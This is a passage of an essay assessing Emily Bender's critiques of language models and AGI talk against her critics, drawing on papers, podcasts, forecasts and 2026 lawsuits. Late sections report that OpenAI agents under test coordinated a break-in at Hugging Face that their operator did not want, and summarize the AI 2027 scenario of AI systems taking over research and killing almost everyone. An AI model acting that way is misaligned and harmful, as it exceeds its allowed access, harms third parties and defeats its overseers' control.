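Merrill and colleagues also constructed a family of languages in which it is impossible. Each program prints whether n is less than M. n is visible and varies between programs, while M is fixed but hidden, and may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "True" for several values of n, the largest being 1,000, and the oracle says yes each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and it will settle on the same representation in both cases, so in one of them it will be wrong for larger values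 of n.

This partly supports Bender. Real text offers far less help than a truthful oracle that answers any question, and even the oracle isn't always enough. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be even harder, though they prove nothing about it.

But their result is narrower than "meaning cannot be learned from form". It requires that the learner never make a mistake, a standard the researchers suggest relaxing. They also note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. Contact with the world wouldn't necessarily help, because a person who ran the programs and saw "True" every time would be just as uncertain about M. The difficulty comes partly from generalizing beyond a finite number of examples, which people also have to do.

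People rely on prior assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, has students explain why an octopus without that preference would have a practically infinite number of theories about the conversation. The preference narrows the options but doesn't guarantee the right one.

The positive result is also consistent with part of Bender's position, because a learner that groups "2+6" with "8" may still not know what eight is. Merrill and colleagues agree that if meaning is reference, an ungrounded system can't have it. They were testing Bender and Koller's further claim that such a system can't even imitate understanding.

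Michael defends much of the 2020 paper. Predicting text doesn't require a model to separate true statements from common beliefs, encyclopedia entries or news reports, so anyone who wants facts from it has to make that distinction themselves. This limitation still matters for how people use LLMs. Michael's broader conclusion, that there was no reason to think language models were more than "powerful statistical summaries of their training data", dates from July 2020, before researchers had traced facts and calculations inside them.

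### "Mathy maths" and SALAMI

Bender also tries to change the words people use. She calls LLMs "synthetic text extruding machines" and suggests replacing "AI" with "mathy maths" or SALAMI. A former member of the Italian parliament proposed SALAMI, which is short for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences". "Does AI understand?" becomes "Does the SALAMI understand?", which she thinks shows at once how ridiculous the question is.

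Kagan-Kans objects that this wins debates by changing the terms. Kagan-Kans argues that "Can mathy maths help us make better decisions?" is a sensible question and that the answer is almost certainly yes.

The objection is right that the substitution changes how a question sounds without changing its answer. "Can three pounds of wet tissue understand?" sounds just as silly, and the answer for a human brain is yes. The exercise is still useful for noticing how much of a claim's appeal came from the word "intelligence". But the substitutes aren't neutral either. "Extruding" suggests pushing dough through a nozzle, which implies that nothing interesting happens inside.

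Bender also suggests "corpus model", a more informative term that she credits to Veres. On a slide defining language models, she prefers it because such a model estimates how likely a string is, given a collection of text. The term is a good name for a base model, but it is less accurate once the model has been trained with reinforcement learning.

Bender makes her better arguments about vocabulary without jokes. In 2020 she and Koller quoted researchers who wrote that BERT "understands sentence relationships". They argued that this was a gross overclaim if "understands" meant what it means for people, and that the researchers should have defined the word if it was a technical term. Either way, such wording encouraged exaggerated news coverage. A critic can accept this argument and still disagree with Bender about what models understand.

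Her later argument is about responsibility. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) discusses how careless metaphors and humanlike wording can hide harms and let people avoid responsibility for them. A sentence such as "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" leaves out the company that built and sold the chatbot. Bender and Nanna Inie argued against such wording in a Tech Policy Press op-ed, and in June 2026 followed it with practical advice in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of Bender and Hanna's podcast.

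This is a good reason to name the company, whether or not its product understands anything, but it doesn't show that every humanlike verb is false. If researchers find that a model stores a fact and uses it to reach an answer, the finding is just as true without words like "knows", but it may be harder to explain.

### Ridicule, insult and one-sidedness

Bender and Hanna defend mockery as a method. On 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, they discussed why it works to keep big technology companies' claims in check. Ridicule suits a product launch, where a company can make ten vague promises in the time it takes to examine one, but it works less well as a reply to an argument. In December 2025, their newsletter ran the headline "Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom", which used "mathy-maths", a phrase meant for testing sentences, to dismiss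 one side of a disagreement.

Bender and Mitchell deny that "stochastic parrot" was an insult, but other people use it dismissively. Ray and Guest (2026) want to keep the phrase, but in *Contra Literacy-Laundering* they criticize people who use it merely to counter hype. They ask for more precision about how the systems work and who bears the burden.

Four days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that people who say this want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match. That is a guess about motives, and it doesn't answer Kagan-Kans's more careful version, which is that anyone arguing for human uniqueness has to show that brains don't also work by prediction. Bender's 2020 paper has a better answer. Its argument concerns the input a learner receives, so a brain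 could work by prediction and still learn meaning, because children share attention and situations with the people who talk to them.

Some of the hostility is about Bender personally. Weil writes that publicly challenging the term "artificial intelligence" was a sure way for a middle-aged woman in a male field to get "branded as a scold". Complaining about her manner doesn't refute her premises, and pointing out sexism in some of the reaction doesn't answer the objections from Michael or from Piantadosi and Hill. Bender has engaged with critics who address her arguments. She debated Manning before a conference audience in 2022, and Michael thanks her for correcting "important misunderstandings" of her argument in comments on a draft.

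Yoav Goldberg, a co-author of the formal paper on meaning, made the most substantial complaint about one-sidedness. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), he endorsed most of *Stochastic Parrots* but thought that it criticized the wrong target and presented political views as if they were settled.

Goldberg argued that the paper was wrong to target size, because small models can also waste energy, learn from bad data and repeat slurs, and some of the largest models were among the more efficient. Gebru replied that the paper counted the size of the training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg answered that the paper had then shown only that size is not enough, not that size does harm.

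Goldberg was right that a small model isn't automatically safe, but went too far in saying that none of the paper's concerns were about size, because very large collections of text are harder to document. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) quotes Bender on another problem with size: when a whole field depends on huge datasets and computing budgets, it shuts out researchers who can't afford them and languages with too little text.

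Goldberg's political objection was that the paper called for models to reflect the world as its authors thought it should be. A model could instead reflect its training text as it is, including slurs. Historians might want such a model, and a filter for abusive posts has to recognize abusive words. Goldberg called the paper's outlook "north-american and left-leaning" and said it should have acknowledged the alternative.

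When Tech Brew asked Bender about the charge of one-sidedness, she said that the paper's research question was about risks because most other work covered only the benefits. She added that nobody can weigh risks against benefits without knowing what a model is for. This is a good defense against the complaint that the paper left out benefits, but Goldberg's complaint was about unstated values, and readers of his post answered it more directly. One pointed out that the disputed section describes what could follow if a model produces abusive text and someone publishes it, so it is a warning, not a rule for every model. Goldberg had already added a note accepting that anyone who read the section that way could set aside the charge of one-sidedness. Another reader objected that text scraped from the web doesn't represent the world as it is. Goldberg replied that he had meant only that a model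 might reflect its data, and that whether this is desirable depends on the use. His point about use is close to what Bender had told Tech Brew.

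## Does dismissing AGI leave society unprepared?

Some of Bender's critics care less about whether she is right about meaning than about what her readers will do. They argue that if influential people say AI is fake, their audience won't regulate it or prepare for its effects, and everyone will suffer if the claim is wrong.

The argument could fail if Bender isn't telling people that AI is fake, if people would regulate it for other reasons, or if much stronger systems never arrive. But the critics don't need to be certain that such systems will arrive. Preparing makes sense when the chance of their arrival, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, is greater than the cost of preparing, so a small chance is enough if the loss is enormous. Someone who opposes preparing has to show that the chance is close to zero or that the cost is higher than it looks, and Bender argues both.

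### How the objection developed

Samuel Bowman, then a language technology researcher at New York University, made an early version of the argument in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). Bowman complained that researchers who wanted to resist hype were making false claims about the limits of the best systems, for example by citing the failures of older models as if they applied to current ones. Bowman expected this to make researchers less credible when they warned about present harms, such as biased résumé screening, and to leave people less prepared for much larger effects later. The loss of credibility should worry Bender too, because she needs policymakers to believe her about present harms.

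In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton brought the argument to a wider audience in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He sided with people who think AI is "real and dangerous" over those who say it "is fake and sucks". He mainly criticized Gary Marcus, admitting that Marcus doesn't exactly call AI fake. But in a passage that Mind Matters reprinted, he complained that Marcus's arguments give that belief "academic credentials and a sheen of empirical rigor".

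The replies showed problems with Newton's two camps. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* argued that AI can both suck and be dangerous. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Willison (2024) cited Benjamin Riley's count of at least nine groups of skeptics. Bender fits neither camp, since she thinks the products do harm partly because companies sell them as something they aren't.

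Dan Kagan-Kans made the argument at greater length in *Transformer* and put Bender at the center of it. *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* had all described chatbots as machines that predict or rearrange words without any intelligence. Kagan-Kans calls Bender "the person probably most responsible" for this view and its spread on the left, but distinguishes her from the people who repeat it. In Kagan-Kans's account, Bender knows that she is defending a philosophical position, while her thirdhand followers take it as a measurement of what AI can do. She also accepts that some narrow uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers, are fine.

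Kagan-Kans compares this to climate denial. Dismissing AI because it "just predicts the next token" is like dismissing carbon dioxide because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, even though it absorbs enough infrared radiation to warm the planet. A description of the mechanism doesn't prove that the results can't matter. This is a good criticism of the word "just", which Bender also objects to. Comparing Bender to climate deniers is less fair, because climate denial helped an industry avoid regulation, while she wants to regulate the AI industry. Researchers also disagree far more about where AI is heading than climate scientists do about warming.

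Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, gave Kagan-Kans a sympathetic explanation for the skepticism. Executives build technology that they say might destroy the world, so people new to the subject conclude that "either they're complete psychopaths or they don't really believe that". He also pointed out that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress have tended to move to companies, partly because companies have the computing power. People who trust universities and distrust companies therefore hear mostly from the skeptics who stayed at universities.

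Kagan-Kans argues that dismissing AGI leads people to wait for a crash when they should be making plans. In fall 2025 *n+1* predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that progress, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5", would stall. Three much stronger models came out within weeks. Bender and Hanna's newsletter had been similarly hopeful that August, when *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) collected headlines about a coming crash and suggested that the tide was turning. Meanwhile, Kagan-Kans writes, hardly anyone on the left was working out what a basic income should look like if AI made one necessary, or whether treaties could slow a race to superintelligence.

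But Kagan-Kans's own examples cast doubt on whether Bender's influence prevents regulation. Bernie Sanders, the best-known politician on the American left, was already warning about AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, was running for Congress on a platform of regulating it, and said constituents came to him worried about what AI could do. Seven months later *The Nation*, one of the four magazines in the essay, published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation, so any hold Bender's view had there didn't last.

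### Bender's answer

Bender doesn't seem to have replied to Kagan-Kans's essay directly, but she has often explained why she opposes talk of AGI and what she wants instead. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper. Bender and the paper's other three listed authors responded with a statement objecting to the letter's focus on imaginary powerful minds. They called for rules requiring companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and answer for what their products do.

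Bender wants regulation, and she thinks existing harms justify it whether or not AGI is coming. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, she and Hanna listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they added that the promise of AGI gives people an excuse to neglect problems they could work on now.

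Bender also argues that fear of AGI helps AI companies. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (September 2026), Bender, Hanna and Muldowney called this fear "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech". They quoted a passage from *The AI Con* that describes "Doomers" and "Boosters" as two sides of one coin, because both believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful. Disconnect suggests that Sam Altman promoted the idea of superintelligence just as governments began discussing regulation after ChatGPT's release, and that accepting this idea leads to rules that suit the industry.

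Executives do gain when investors and officials believe that they are building something of historic importance. But "inevitable" misdescribes the view of people who are trying to stop it. Goudarzi (2023) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI isn't a tsunami, and that its makers could slow down if it worries them so much. Many of the people Bender calls doomers agree. When Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk in spring 2026, he complained that there had been no pause in AI development and no treaty.

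Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, watched clips of that panel on their podcast with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. When panelist David Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years, Bender replied that she would be too, because "I think it's never gonna happen!" That puts p at or near zero. The episode contains little argument for such confidence. Bender and Hanna's stronger objections were to the evidence for rapid progress and to how the panel assigned responsibility.

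Maréchal pointed out that nobody discussing nuclear weapons imagines that the bombs make the decisions. She thought the panel had given all the agency to an imaginary machine and excused the people who build and sell it. Hanna made the same point about agents, arguing that someone decides to connect a model to a critical system and that person should be accountable. This is a strong argument about liability, but it doesn't show that the systems are weak, since a person can be responsible for releasing something they can't control.

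Bender also objected to modeling an AI treaty on nuclear arms control. Governments in nuclear agreements made promises about their own weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have them make promises about private companies. But governments already make such promises. Under the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals made by private companies.

### Does it matter whether the system understands?

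A year earlier, Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, had reviewed *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, progress accelerates, and in one of two endings the systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. The forecasters wrote that they made concrete predictions so that people could later check who was right, and encouraged others to disagree in public. Bender called the scenario "just science fiction". Hanna said she didn't want to debate people whose every assumption she rejected, and Bender said that she and Hanna would ridicule them.

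Hanna, who has studied protest, did make a substantial criticism. The scenario includes only one protest, of 10,000 people in Washington, which is small for that city, and otherwise treats the public like background characters in a video game. It leaves out unions, elections and public anger, which are much of what might stop the forecast from coming true.

In a footnote, the forecasters say that it makes no difference to their story whether AI systems truly understand, and that readers may substitute "behaves as if it understands". Bender replied that it makes a great difference, because someone who trusts a chatbot's output is in a very different position from someone who knows it is synthetic text.

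Bender and her critics are talking about different dangers. Bender is right that it matters to a patient or a student whether a chatbot understands the answer it gives, but if an AI agent attacks someone's computer, all that matters to that person is what the agent can do. Bender's 2020 argument is about understanding, so it can't show that a system without understanding will be too weak to be dangerous.

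### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Krueger had claimed on the Sanders panel that progress consistently exceeded expectations. Maréchal asked Bender and Hanna whether there was evidence for anything he was saying, and Bender wondered how to show policymakers how often predictions by people like him had failed. Hanna said that good scores on coding tests don't establish that a model can do real work, and Bender again raised the problem of hidden training data.

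In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the general public missed by the most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

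Todd's finding that company leaders were slightly too optimistic gives Bender some support. The rest of the scoring supports Krueger, at least for those 18 months. It doesn't show that AGI is close, and revenue partly measures how well companies sell. But anyone who had assumed that progress would stall would have planned badly.

Krueger also said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code. Hanna called that "bullshit" and asked for evidence. Five months later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

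The same critics of Bender point to what agents have done outside the laboratory. Futrelle recounts that in July 2026 a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May Bender had described agents as text machines connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world", but coordination on this scale wasn't random. In a reading list, Bender and colleagues recommended an article by Salvaggio that disputes the claim that the models "escaped containment", and they are right that OpenAI chose to run the test and has to answer for it. But they also repeated the book's judgment from 2025 that the evidence for doom scenarios is "thin" or "even nonexistent". Though far from an extinction, the break-in is evidence for one step in those scenarios, in which many agents work together on something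 their operator didn't want.

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Rutger Bregman grants that Bender and Gebru were right about machine-made junk on the web, biased data and energy use, but says that their "central conviction", that AI was about to hit a wall, has collapsed. That conviction is closer to what *n+1* predicted than to the 2021 paper, which mainly argued that larger models would do more harm. Bender did later predict a limit, saying that superintelligence will never happen, and nothing so far has refuted that.

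Much of the evidence on Bender's side comes from lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different ages. The chatbot company Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, announced its bankruptcy two days before the eight states sued, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026).

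No court has yet decided whether the states' claims are true, but the alleged harms are the kinds that Bender and her co-authors feared in 2021, when they warned that people read a mind into fluent text. The states didn't need a theory of AGI to sue, which supports her view that governments can act without one.

### Will AI replace your job?

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna wrote that "AI is not going to replace your job" but will make it "a lot shittier". Kagan-Kans calls this picture "practically Cubist" because in it, management is trying to fill workers' roles with something that isn't real and can't do the work.

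But the two claims are compatible. An employer can cut staff or pay because a machine does the work cheaply and badly, or because the threat of using one makes workers easier to pressure. The journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, takes roughly this view. In Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, he describes bosses using the technology as leverage to deskill workers and make their jobs less secure.

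The evidence on AI and employment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

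Bender and Hanna's sentence has held up so far for most people who already have a job. It is less reassuring for people looking for their first one, because a company can stop hiring junior staff without replacing anyone's job. The sentence is also a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, which employment figures from 2026 can't confirm.

### Do present harms and future risks compete?

Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He also argued that most of this kind of discussion is advertising for the industry, Aftermath reported. Catherine Bracy, whose organization TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, found Merchant persuasive but mostly sided with the critics. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy argues that it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society and the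 left needs a program for "both what it is now and what it could be". The coalition assumes that AI's effects will be profound and works on rules for it. Bracy thinks dismissing the technology makes it impossible to tell the public why any of this matters.

Bracy also describes a conference in New Orleans organized by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. Religious leaders, right-wing influencers, left-wing campaigners and parents whose children had been hurt or killed by AI worked on a joint declaration there. A mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot spoke to people who had come partly because they feared superintelligence. On this occasion at least, she had a larger audience because people were worried about future AI.

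Bender and Hanna dislike such alliances. On their podcast, Maréchal said that progressives were joining with effective altruists, whose movement funds much work on AI risk, on the theory that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Maréchal added that the movement's money in congressional primaries made this easier. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (November 2026) accused leading Democrats of responding to voters' rejection of data centers by moving closer to the tech industry and "AI safety" "grifters". The worry is reasonable, since politicians have limited time and may neglect their constituents' problems to focus on the risks that donors care about.

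But Bender's own example suggests that the crowding out has been modest. She noted that one of Senator Schumer's nine forums on AI was entirely about existential risk, which left eight for other topics. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier evidently saw no need to choose between existential risk and other risks. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and he also endorsed the argument of Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that more urgent risks deserve more weight.

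Many of the measures are the same, too. If companies had to disclose what they train on, as Bender and her co-authors asked in 2023, outsiders could look for bias and check whether a model's test scores are meaningful. Liability works for both kinds of harm. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit seeks to hold a company responsible for its decisions, as Bender and Hanna ask, over the kind of event that the people they mock had been warning about.

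Bender's approach does fall short in what it asks people to do. RSS Parrot's feed of the *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* newsletter lists advice from 2026 on refusing to let a doctor record you and a report on journalists striking over AI. Such refusal can work well against a product that a hospital or an employer wants you to accept, but it does little against a system that someone else is running. Nobody asked Hugging Face to take part in OpenAI's test, so it had no chance to refuse.
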